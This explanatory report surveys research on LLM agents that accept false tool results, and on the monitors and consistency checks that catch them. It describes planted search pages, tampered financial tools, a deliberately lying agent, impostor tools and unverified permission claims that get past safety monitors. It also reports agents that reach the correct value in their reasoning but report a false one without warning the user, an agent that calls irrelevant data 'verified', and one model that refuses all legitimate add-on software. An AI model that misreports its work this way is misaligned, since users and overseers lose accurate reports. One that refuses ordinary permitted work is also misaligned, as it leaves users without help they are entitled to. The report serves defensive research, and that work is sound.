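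The agents could still have found the true figure, because the proxy falsified only the specific figure that the question called for. An agent could have checked a false average by asking for the sum and the count, or by reading the rows, and its instructions warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. Agents requested nothing further in any of the 48 reviews with a false result, but they ran a different query in 10 of the 48 reviews with a true result. This is likely because the true result contradicted the earlier answer, which gave the agent something to investigate, while the false result confirmed that answer. If so, the agent's review was itself a consistency check and, like the others, missed false results that agreed with each other.

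The first stage included another version that supports this explanation. Each tool result contained the figure three times, once as a number and twice as text. When the proxy falsified only the number, the agent answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly. The number and the text would match in an unaltered result, so the result itself contained evidence of the fault.

Tao and Yin also tested unreliable re-checking by running the three two-attempt methods on 131 tasks, with each suitable result having a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of being false. In 101 of these 1,572 runs, the agent checked and still gave the false answer. Tao and Yin caution against concluding that these agents ignored the truth. In 78 of the runs, every relevant check returned false evidence. In the other 23, at least one check came back unaltered, but the automatic scorer could match a result to the right answer in only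 one run.

At the 100% setting, Tao and Yin detected no blind adoption. The agents checked in at least 90% of the runs that contained a false result, but in 3% to 38% of those runs, depending on the kind of task and the method, they checked and still adopted the false answer. An operator who measured only whether agents check their work would rate them highly despite these errors.

Even the successful checks in ToxicBench relied on rereading the same source files. If those files had been wrong, the false result would have passed the check.

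### Doubts that don't change the answer

An agent can't know in advance what an invented store earned, so ToxicBench provides little evidence about agents that can compare a result with their own knowledge. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks where they often had relevant knowledge. The models answered factual questions with a web search, did arithmetic with a program that runs code, and summarised documents with a subagent. The researchers falsified the answer in each tool's results and counted how often the false answer appeared in the model's final answer.

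Models adopted plausible falsehoods in 68% of cases for web search, 40% for the subagent and 36% for code. Some of this is reasonable, since people give models tools to provide information the models don't have. But a false result can also displace something a model already knows. On items that models had answered correctly without a tool, they adopted the false answer 56%, 27% and 34% of the time, respectively.

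Models notice some absurd results. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the share of false answers that models adopted fell from 68% to 13%. The drop was smaller for code. Models still accepted about a quarter of the numbers that were off by a factor of 2 to about 100.

More capable models did somewhat better but were still often misled. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a subset of the search questions. All four adopted the plausible falsehood about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted it in 33% to 40% of cases.

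The models' written reasoning shows that many had noticed a problem. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from the code tool, their reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. But across all the models, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted a false search or code result included a warning to the user.

A monitor could use this by checking whether an agent's answer follows from its reasoning. The check should raise an alarm if the agent works out the right number and then reports a different one. Its success would depend heavily on the model, though. The reasoning summaries available for GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4% of such code runs. These percentages cover only runs in which a model adopted a false result, so they don't show how often a monitor would raise false alarms when models express groundless doubts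 about true results.

Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models, which are the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The classifiers could tell false code results from true ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000. But activations depend on what the model has read, so this method may not catch a misinformed agent whose transcript looks normal. The classifiers presumably worked because the models can do some arithmetic or because the altered numbers looked unusual, and neither would help with the swapped store labels.

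Financial advice is a harder case because an agent may know something about the companies, but the user's suitability rules depend on scores from a tool. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed 23-turn conversations between ten users and agents that recommended stocks. The agents chose from ten stocks, each with a risk score from 1 to 5. In the tampered version, the tools returned altered risk scores and biased headlines.

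All seven models used the tampered tool data, and 65% to 93% of their turns, depending on the model, included a stock too risky for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate. Clean conversations already had rates of 46% to 78%, partly because ten stocks offer so few safe choices, so tampering caused only some of these bad recommendations. Wu and colleagues found that no model explicitly questioned the tools' reliability in 1,563 tampered turns. Claude recognised that the risk scores were reversed in about five of its 230 turns, but still used them.

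The usual measure of recommendation quality hardly changed, because it tests whether the stocks are relevant to the user, not whether they are safe. Wu and colleagues also tried a monitor that compared each reported risk score with a reference score for the same stock. It caught the full attack every time, but it missed risk scores that were wrong by one point or less and couldn't detect biased headlines when the numbers were true. The monitor also needs reference scores that the attacker hasn't changed, which a transcript alone doesn't provide.

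A later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, extends the experiment to eight models and adds two kinds of self-check. Instructing an agent to verify its own work failed because the agent read the same tampered data again. A cross-check against the model's own knowledge flagged tampering in 99–100% of turns on one frontier model, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. The value of those flags depends on how often the cross-check also flags honest data. Even if it rarely does, the flags have to go somewhere other than the agent, such as to an operator who could block the recommendation.

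Prompts that encourage scepticism modestly reduced how often models adopted false results in experiments by Yang and colleagues. Telling models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced average adoption across six models from 75% to 70% for search, from 39% to 35% for the subagent and from 40% to 30% for code. Asking models to compare results with their own knowledge worked better for search, where adoption fell to 68%. But it also lowered accuracy from 94% to 91% when the search results were true, because the models sometimes rejected correct information.

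### When most of the evidence is still true

Some models resist false evidence very well when they can see true evidence next to it. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models using SearchGEO, a framework with 44 advice questions on health, money, law and consumer technology. They planted pages promoting a particular product or service among the search results, and counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended it. They ran each question once without an attack and once under each of six forms of attack, for a total of 308 cases per model.

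No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while 0.8% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions almost never worked on any model, but pages made to look like trustworthy evidence worked much more often. The most successful form, which worked 37% of the time on average, combined an authoritative-looking source with a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both.

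In each attack, the planted pages replaced at most three of the ten search results. This probably explains much of why these rates are lower than those in the other experiments. The table compares the same two models' results with different amounts of true evidence, though only roughly, because the rates measure different things.

| Model | Experiment | True evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
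| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chen and colleagues | At least seven of ten search results | Recommended the attacker's choice in 0% of attacks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tao and Yin, numerical tasks | The source table, if the agent reads it | Blindly adopted 20% of false results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wu and colleagues | Mainly the model's own knowledge | Recommended an unsuitable stock in 93% of turns |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Chen and colleagues | At least seven of ten search results | Recommended the attacker's choice in 0.8% of attacks |
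| GPT-5.4-mini | Tao and Yin, numerical tasks | The source table, if the agent reads it | Blindly adopted 62% of false results |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Yang and colleagues, web search | Mainly the model's own knowledge | Adopted 72% of plausible falsehoods |

A model's score in one of these experiments is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in another. An operator who read only the SearchGEO results might trust GPT-5.4-mini with the retail chain's database, where it would have a single pair of figures and nothing to compare them with.

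These experiments all used planted errors. Wu and colleagues used synthetic market data, Chen and colleagues kept their fake pages off the open web, and Tao and Yin say they haven't tested naturally occurring errors. None of the studies documents a deployed agent acting on false data, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

The two most resistant models in SearchGEO seem to have resisted the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mostly on what it already knew. More searching didn't guarantee safety, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per case and still fell for 9.1% of the attacks.

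An agent that resists false results can also be unhelpful when there is no attack. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini ten questions about which add-on to install for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Without an attack, Claude gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons entirely. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer to all ten. When the search results promoted an add-on that didn't exist, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the command to install it. Claude's perfect resistance is less impressive because it also rejected legitimate software.

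Asking a misled model to review its own answer is unlikely to help much. For attacks involving consumer technology, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1. A separate copy of GPT-5.4-mini, which saw only the question and the answer, also rated them. After successful attacks, the models rated their own answers 0.61 on average, while the separate judge rated them 0.30. After failed attacks, the ratings differed by only 0.05, so the judge wasn't uniformly stricter.

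Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, was much more likely to follow a planted product recommendation when it appeared to come from more sources. It did so in 39% of cases with one planted page, 55% with two pages that seemed to come from different kinds of source, and 77% with three. Repeating the same page made almost no difference. The model gave weight to agreement between seemingly separate sources, which is usually sensible, but a single attacker had written all the pages.

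## When agreement between agents is evidence

An agent is unlikely to notice that a result is false if it has nothing to compare the result with, but another agent in the system might contradict it. If the analyst reports that store B earned 300,000 and four other agents report 450,000, the operator will see a conflict even though every agent reasoned well.

Whether this happens depends on where the other agents got their figures. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a paper on how language models judge duplicated news, mentions a newsroom rule for the same problem. Journalists who need two sources for a story count independent sources, not the outlets that printed it.

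### What five matching answers are worth

Evidence is independent of a tool result if whatever corrupted the result could not also have corrupted the evidence. Whether evidence is independent therefore depends on the fault. Suppose an employee exported the stores' revenues from the database to a spreadsheet last week. If the query tool swaps the store labels on the revenues it returns, the spreadsheet is independent evidence, and comparing the tool's result with it will reveal the error. If the labels were already swapped in the database, the spreadsheet will contain the same error.

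Now suppose five agents each report which store earned less. Each agent uses a separate source, each source is wrong with probability 0.1, and an error in one source makes errors in the others no more likely. The probability that all five are wrong is

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001*

or one in 100,000. If all five agents use the same source, the probability is 0.1.

Five matching answers are much stronger evidence when the agents use separate sources than when they share one. If each source is wrong on one in ten yes-or-no questions and the sources err independently, all five agents are right about 59% of the time and all five are wrong once in 100,000 times. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong about once in 59,000 times. If the agents share one such source, they always agree and are wrong one time in ten, so the other four answers add no evidence to the first.

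Most real sources are only partly independent. Suppose a common fault corrupts all five sources with probability 0.02, and each source also fails on its own often enough to bring its total error rate to 0.1. The probability that all five are wrong is then slightly over 0.02, about 2,000 times the probability for fully independent sources. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common fault, so adding a sixth source subject to the same fault would hardly reduce it.

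### Agents that can answer from their own knowledge

Other agents are most likely to contradict a misinformed one when they already know something about the question. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of three agents that debated questions about common sense, morality and general knowledge. They gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all three of the agents, and told no agent to deceive the others. They also took a majority vote among three copies of the model that answered separately, again giving the passage to between zero and three of them.

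When one agent had read the passage, it disagreed with any given peer in 50–93% of cases, depending on the model and the task. For agents that hadn't read it, the figure was 7–39%. A monitor that compared the agents' answers could therefore have detected a difference, although it would also have raised some false alarms.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the simple vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. The two other agents could outvote the misinformed one if they kept their answers, but in a debate it sometimes persuaded them. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

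When all three agents had read the passage, accuracy was 14 to 47 points lower than when none had. Debate now often beat simple voting, by up to 24 points, perhaps because an agent that doubted the passage could tell the others. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable also helped, raising accuracy by up to 18 points when the agents voted. But although the agents could also use their own knowledge, a fully misinformed group did worse than a single agent that had never seen the passage.

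Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so these figures describe particularly effective falsehoods. But the test was easy in another way, because the models had a reasonable chance of answering correctly without any passage, unlike an agent asked what store B earned.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The agents' own knowledge may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

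Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but models from different companies did not always err independently. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and model design. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the mistakes that the first still makes.

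Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, their effective number is

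*k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, less than one such item would be expected. The models all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed. However, the models were also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. A separate study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), estimated that ten models were worth about 3.5 votes.

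A majority vote can hide a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. A monitor that checked for any disagreement would therefore have had more information than the final vote provided, but it would also have flagged many questions that the majority got right.

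A single false tool result could also mislead several models at once if it matches a misconception they share. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found in experiments that a model adopts a false claim more often when the claim matches a wrong answer it already found plausible.

### One agent with the tool

Many systems divide the work so that only one agent can use a particular tool, as in AgentDriver, where only the perception agent calls functions. The other agents then have few chances to contradict the agent that has the tool.

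In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied groups of five agents that had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each agent saw only some of the moves, with some overlap, but together they had enough information to find the answer. One agent, whose observations included the object's final location, reported honestly in half the runs and lied in the other half. The researchers used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, with 120 stories per model in each version.

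Before the agents shared anything, more than 75% of the other four agents' votes were "unknown". After three rounds of discussion, a majority of those four named the correct location in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the runs with a lie.

The lying agent was hostile, because it knew the right answer and tried to stop the others from finding it. A misinformed agent wouldn't invent new arguments to protect a false claim, so it might do less damage. But the other agents would still depend on its report for the part of the story they hadn't seen.

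The overlapping observations created some conflict. About half of the deceived groups that missed the truth chose the false location, while the rest reached no consensus. An operator who treated a lack of consensus as an alarm would have caught roughly 43% of the deceived groups, but would also have flagged about 23% of the honest ones.

Honest agents continued to spread the false report after the lying agent had left the discussion. Adding observers who had seen none of the moves reduced the number of false majorities. It didn't help the group find the truth, because these observers could doubt a report but had nothing to replace it with.

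In the store example, the analyst and the reviewer have no overlapping evidence that could contradict the query agent. An agent that plans deliveries might help if it knew that store B received far more stock than store A. The operator could then compare the delivery agent with the query agent, provided the stock records didn't come from the faulty database.

### Many agents with the same tool

If the labels in the database have been swapped, every agent that queries it will get the same false figures, and none will contradict the others. Giving every agent access to the database is therefore no better at exposing this error than relying on one query agent.

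He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose a way to measure this weakness when a group votes on an action. Suppose at least *m* agents have to approve. For each possible fault, the operator lists every agent whose evidence it could affect. The group's resilience is the smallest number of faults that could together reach *m* agents:

*κ = smallest number of faults whose lists together contain at least m agents*

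The table applies this to five agents that vote on which store to close, with three votes needed.

| Where the agents get the stores' revenues | κ |
|---|---|
| All five query the database | 1 |
| Two query the database, and the others use till records, bank deposits and the annual report | 2 |
| The same, but accountants compiled the annual report from the database | 1 |
| Each uses a separate source | 3 |

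If the accountants used the database, three agents rely on that one source, and three are enough to decide the vote. An operator who didn't know how the accountants compiled the report would wrongly give the group a score of 2, so the accuracy of the measure depends on the record of where the evidence came from.

Adding agents doesn't raise a low score if the number of votes needed stays at three. A fault that could reach three agents before can still reach them, and the new agents may form other groups of three that share a weakness. Using different models doesn't help either when they all read the same false result. In an example from He and Yu where two approvals are needed, it takes two evidence faults to cause a wrong approval when a single model does three reviews, each of separate evidence, but only one when three different models read the same evidence. Using different models still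 protects against a fault in one model.

He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations but don't test it on working agents. Their measure also treats every agent that a fault can reach as one that it could mislead. Some agents might notice the problem, so a group with a score of 1 won't necessarily fail whenever that fault occurs.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

In the early 1980s, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport asked how computers could reach agreement when some of them might behave arbitrarily. A computer that does so is called Byzantine. It might send false messages, stay silent, or send different messages to different computers. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if the other computers still reach the same decision.

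The classical requirement is

*n ≥ 3f + 1*

where *n* is the number of members and *f* is the largest number that may be Byzantine. A group of four can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

In a voting protocol for networks with unpredictable delays, the group can't wait for all *n* votes, because the *f* Byzantine members might never reply. It therefore has to act on *n − f* matching votes. Any two sets of *n − f* voters share at least *n − 2f* members. If at least one shared member is honest, the group can't approve two conflicting decisions, because an honest member won't vote for both. To guarantee an honest shared member, *n − 2f* must be at least *f + 1*, so *n* must be at least *3f + 1*.

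In a group of four with one Byzantine member, a decision needs three votes. Any two sets of three share at least two members, so at least one of the shared members is honest. In a group of three, a decision would need two votes, and two pairs might share only the Byzantine member, which could vote to close store A in one pair and store B in the other.

Suppose seven agents use such a protocol to decide which store to close. All seven read the swapped figures and vote to close store B. No agent has broken the protocol, so none is Byzantine and the protocol works as intended. It guarantees that the agents reach the same decision, but not that their shared evidence is true.

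*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also counts agents as faulty if they follow the protocol but give wrong answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. If the operator also counts agents misled by a tool, all seven are faulty, which exceeds the limit of two. In a group of 100, the limit would rise to 33, but the same database would mislead all 100.

An agent with a false input also doesn't look faulty to the other members. It proves its identity, replies on time and sends everyone the same vote. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) calls a wrong judgment by such an agent an epistemic fault and counts these faults separately from Byzantine ones. Suppose the operator expects at most *e* rule-following agents to endorse the same false claim. Together with the *f* Byzantine agents, they could give the claim *f + e* votes, so approval has to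 require more than that.

This can work if the agents' mistakes are mostly separate. But if every agent reads and accepts the same false result, then *e = n − f*, and approval would require more than *n* votes, which is impossible. No voting threshold can both allow decisions and protect the group from that result.

Language-model agents may also struggle to reach the agreement that Byzantine fault tolerance is supposed to provide. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a number. Each agent started with a random value between 0 and 50, and in each round it proposed a value, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a valid consensus if every honest agent ended with the same number and at least one of them had started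 with it.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without Byzantine agents ended in valid consensus. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. By model, it was 15.8% for Qwen3-8B and 67.4% for Qwen3-14B. Warning the Qwen3-14B agents that Byzantine agents might be present reduced their rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

These are small models from a single family, so agreement rates may be much higher for current frontier models. Still, a failure to agree can be weak evidence of an attack. An operator who treated every failure as an alarm would have flagged more than half of these clean runs. Agents that all read the same revenue figures would presumably disagree less often than agents that start with random numbers.

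Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest ones. The groups succeeded less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid value. A shared false tool result, by contrast, makes agreement easier. The game also doesn't test whether agents agree on the truth, because any honest agent's starting number is an acceptable answer.

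### How doubts disappear between agents

Even when an agent has a reason for doubt, the doubt may not reach the agent that makes the decision. The query agent might write that the database returned 300,000 for store B and that nobody has verified the figure. A summary could shorten this to "store B earned 300,000".

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this loss verification-status laundering. Hu tested it with claims about permission. A model acting as a safety monitor approved or refused actions such as giving a contractor access to company data. The test set had 40 risky actions that were acceptable only with verified permission, and 16 safe ones.

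Each monitor received every action four times, each time with a different note. The first note made no claim about permission. The second gave an agent's assertion that the action was authorised and marked it "UNVERIFIED". The third stated that the action was authorised, with no label, and the fourth marked that claim "VERIFIED". For six of the eleven monitors, the table shows the percentage of risky actions each approved.

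| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No marker | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 5 | 60 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75 | 9 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 6 | 99 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 48 | 100 | 100 |

For monitors that responded to a warning that a claim was unverified, removing the warning made the claim almost as persuasive as a verified one. The warning had no effect on other monitors. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, approved 4% of the risky actions when nobody claimed they were authorised, and 99% when someone made the claim but marked it as unverified.

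Hu also checked whether ordinary models remove the warning when there is no attacker. Models that wrote summaries removed it completely in 10–13% of cases. Models that compressed notes for storage in an agent's memory removed it completely in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model. When a note passed through both a summary model and a memory model, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky actions. They approved 0–5% when they received the original warning.

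Using a better summarising model only partly solved the problem. Some wording about verification survived in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the permission as fact and put the warning at the end, where it was no longer clear which claim it applied to.

With the warning in place, the three monitors in the full pipeline refused between 47% and 100% of the safe actions. They had become more cautious overall but no better at telling safe actions from risky ones. Telling monitors to reject unverified permission worked for some models, but it made one more vulnerable and caused another to reject many legitimate requests.

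Hu's experiments concern permission, so they don't directly measure what happens to doubts about facts. A summarising model could drop a caveat about revenue just as easily, but it is less certain that the next agent would have acted on the caveat, because models often use a tool result even after noticing a problem with it.

Repeating a claim can make it seem better supported while its caveats get lost. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested how models choose between conflicting information from sources with different credibility. Without repetition, the models tended to prefer a government source to a social media account. That preference reversed when the account's information appeared twice, even though both copies came from the same account. Instructing models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

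In the SearchGEO experiments, Gemini 3 Flash mostly ignored such copies but gave weight to sources that seemed separate. Agents can accidentally give the impression of separate sources. In the retail chain, the query agent's message, the analyst's recommendation and the reviewer's approval all state that store B earned less. An agent that reads all three may count them as three sources, although the system queried the database only once.

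## Checks on tools and sources

The query agent, the analyst and the reviewer all repeat the same database reply, so a checker needs information that didn't come from that reply. This could be another record of the same sales, a fact about the stores that any correct answer must fit, or the tool's replies to questions whose answers the operator already knows. An operator can also inspect the tool's code or limit what an agent may do with an unconfirmed figure.

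### Looking the fact up elsewhere

The most direct check is to get the same fact from a separate source and compare the two. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that does this for high-stakes claims. If an agent reports that a stock closed at $150 and a separate finance service gives $148.50, the system flags the difference. The system also fetches the web pages an agent cites and reruns the agent's calculations. These checks add 200–500 milliseconds.

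The retail chain could compare the database with its bank deposits. Card fees and refunds make deposits differ slightly from revenue, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. With a tolerance of 10,000, it would still catch the swapped labels, which change each store's figure by 150,000. But it would miss a fault that moved 5,000 from one store to the other. In a year when the stores were only 8,000 apart, that fault could make the wrong store look weaker.

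The bank also reports deposits by account, not by store, so someone at the chain has to supply a list of which account belongs to which store. If that list comes from the faulty database, the deposits may appear under the wrong stores too. When the two sources do disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so a person or a third source is needed to settle it.

Querying the same source twice doesn't provide independent confirmation. In *Nomad* (2026), a verifier agent checks the findings of an explorer agent without seeing its reasoning, but it uses the same data sources and tools. This should catch a finding that the explorer made up, but not the swapped labels, because the verifier would query the same database. Tao and Yin found in a controlled experiment that a second attempt helps when the agent receives a true result, whether or not it was told to verify.

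*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) shows when asking the same source twice works. For each query, the checker draws two results and accepts them if at least half of the distinct words in the pair appear in both. Otherwise, the agent receives a message that there were no results. In tests with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the checker accepted no corrupted results. It accepted 527 of 1,043 results when 30% were corrupted, 257 of 1,106 when half were, and 106 of 1,279 when 70% were.

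This perfect record depends on the simulator drawing the two results independently. If a fraction *c* of results is corrupted, both draws are clean with probability *(1 − c)²*, or 49%, 25% and 9% at the three settings, which is close to the acceptance rates of 51%, 23% and 8%. A database with swapped labels would return the same false figures in both draws, and the checker would accept them.

At 30% corruption, the check also discarded about half of the results. Qwen's score on the question-answering task still rose by 0.5 to 5.9 points, but a Llama model's score fell by 1.7 to 4.8 points.

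*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much a separate source helps when most tools are wrong. Four detection programs reported whether a network connection was harmless or part of an attack, and a language model combined their reports into a verdict. Zhang made one, two or three of the programs report the same wrong answer, without planting any instructions.

The separate source was a simple comparison that bypassed all four programs. It took the raw measurements of a connection and looked for similar connections among labelled examples. For a connection *x* and a possible class *y*, such as "harmless", the score is

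*T(x, y) = distance from x to the nearest example of another class / distance from x to the nearest example of y*

A score above 1 supports *y*. In Zhang's system, the language model receives these scores when the programs' reports conflict with each other or with the comparison. The table gives accuracy (in percent) with the same programs corrupted throughout.

| Corrupted programs | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-7B, reports only | Qwen2.5-7B in Zhang's system | Comparison alone |
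|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 of 4 | 71 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 of 4 | 31 | 29 | 91 | 100 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 | 7 | 87 | 100 |

With three corrupted programs, the majority vote was always wrong, while the system with the separate comparison was usually right. But the comparison alone was always right, so the programs and the language model added nothing on this dataset. Few operators have a second source that accurate. When Zhang put errors into the labelled examples, they carried over into the system's answers. With those errors present and at most one program corrupted, counting the comparison as a fifth vote worked better than using it to test the other programs' answers. Zhang concludes that verification moves trust "from the tools to the check", which the operator then has to measure and protect.

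### Testing whether a result is possible

A checker without a second source can still test a result against rules that any true result must satisfy. *When Tools Fail* (2026) gives examples of errors that basic logic should expose: a count of −5, a percentage of 150, a stated total of ten beside a list of two items, and a product listed as available with no stock. A program can test for all of these in a fraction of a second.

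Such a test can expose swapped labels only if it treats the two stores differently. A sum doesn't, because 300,000 and 450,000 add up to 750,000 in either order. Neither does a rule that revenue must be positive, since it applies equally to both stores. A physical limit on one store might work. Suppose store A has a single till that can process at most 12,000 sales a year. If the fault has also swapped the sales counts, the database lists B's 15,000 sales under A, which is more than A's till can process. If the till could process 20,000, the swapped records would pass.

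Agents may not choose the right test. In one task from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent must reconcile a person's heart-rate peaks with location and symptom logs, but the location record is physically impossible. None of eleven models challenged the record. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that doesn't test whether locations are plausible, then reported that the timestamps "have been verified".

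Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) take this choice away from the model in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. An API is the interface through which one program requests data from another. It fails silently when it reports success but returns data that doesn't match the request, for example because it ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong. These failures occur without any attacker. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs and found at least one such fault in 11 of them, with some returning counts up to 691 times too large.

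Their system, SilentGuard, runs in the harness, the code that carries out the agent's tool calls. When an agent asks how many records meet a condition *C* as well as some other requirements *R*, the harness sends two more queries and tests whether

*N(R and C) + N(R and not C) = N(R)*

where *N* is the count that the API returns. Suppose store B made 15,000 sales, of which 2,000 were above 100. If the API ignores the condition on size, it returns 15,000 for sales above 100, 15,000 for sales not above 100, and 15,000 for all of B's sales. The first two should add up to the third, so the harness knows that something is wrong without knowing the true count. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the query.

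Dip and colleagues compared several ways of using a failed test. The table shows averages over seven open models. The unguarded agent, included for comparison, has no test.

| What happens after a failed test | Wrong answers when the API is faulty | Correct answers when it works |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The agent receives a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The agent receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
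| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone barely reduced wrong answers, even though the agents' stated confidence fell and many mentioned the warning in their answers. This matches Yang and colleagues' finding that models often use a result even after noticing a problem with it. Allowing agents to give no answer helped a lot on average, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count worked on every model, and on three versions of GPT-5.6 it cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

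The extra queries mattered as much as the enforcement. When a language-model judge could block suspicious results but didn't have access to those queries, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, compared with 6.1% when it did. Without the queries, the judge has no reason to block a false count that looks normal.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. When a quarter of tasks contained a fault, it answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% for an unguarded agent. It needs extra queries for each count but no extra calls to a language model. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's work with its tool outputs and gives the agent feedback on what to correct, without blocking it. With this monitor, the share of runs in which agents recovered correctly rose from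 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share with a fabricated answer fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with SilentGuard's because the faults and tasks were different.

SilentGuard would accept the swapped stores. Suppose store A made 10,000 sales, of which 1,500 were above 100. A query about store B would return 1,500 large sales, 8,500 others and 10,000 in total, so the two parts add up to the total. The test also passes when it splits sales by store, because sales at B and sales not at B still add up to all sales. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a fault that keeps its tests true.

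### Asking questions with known answers

An operator who can't check the answer they need from a tool can check other answers from the same tool. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. The test is meant to detect impostors that keep a trusted tool's name and description but behave differently.

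When the operator first admits a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test questions and stores the replies. Before an agent later uses the tool, ProbeID repeats some or all of these questions. It removes details that should vary, such as timestamps, from the replies and measures how far the new ones differ from the stored ones. If they differ too much, it blocks the call.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks, replacing calculators, unit converters and similar tools with impostors. They detected false results by also sending each call to the genuine tool. Without ProbeID, 93 of 1,476 checkable calls returned a false result, affecting 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting nine tasks, and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. When the tools were genuine, it refused none.

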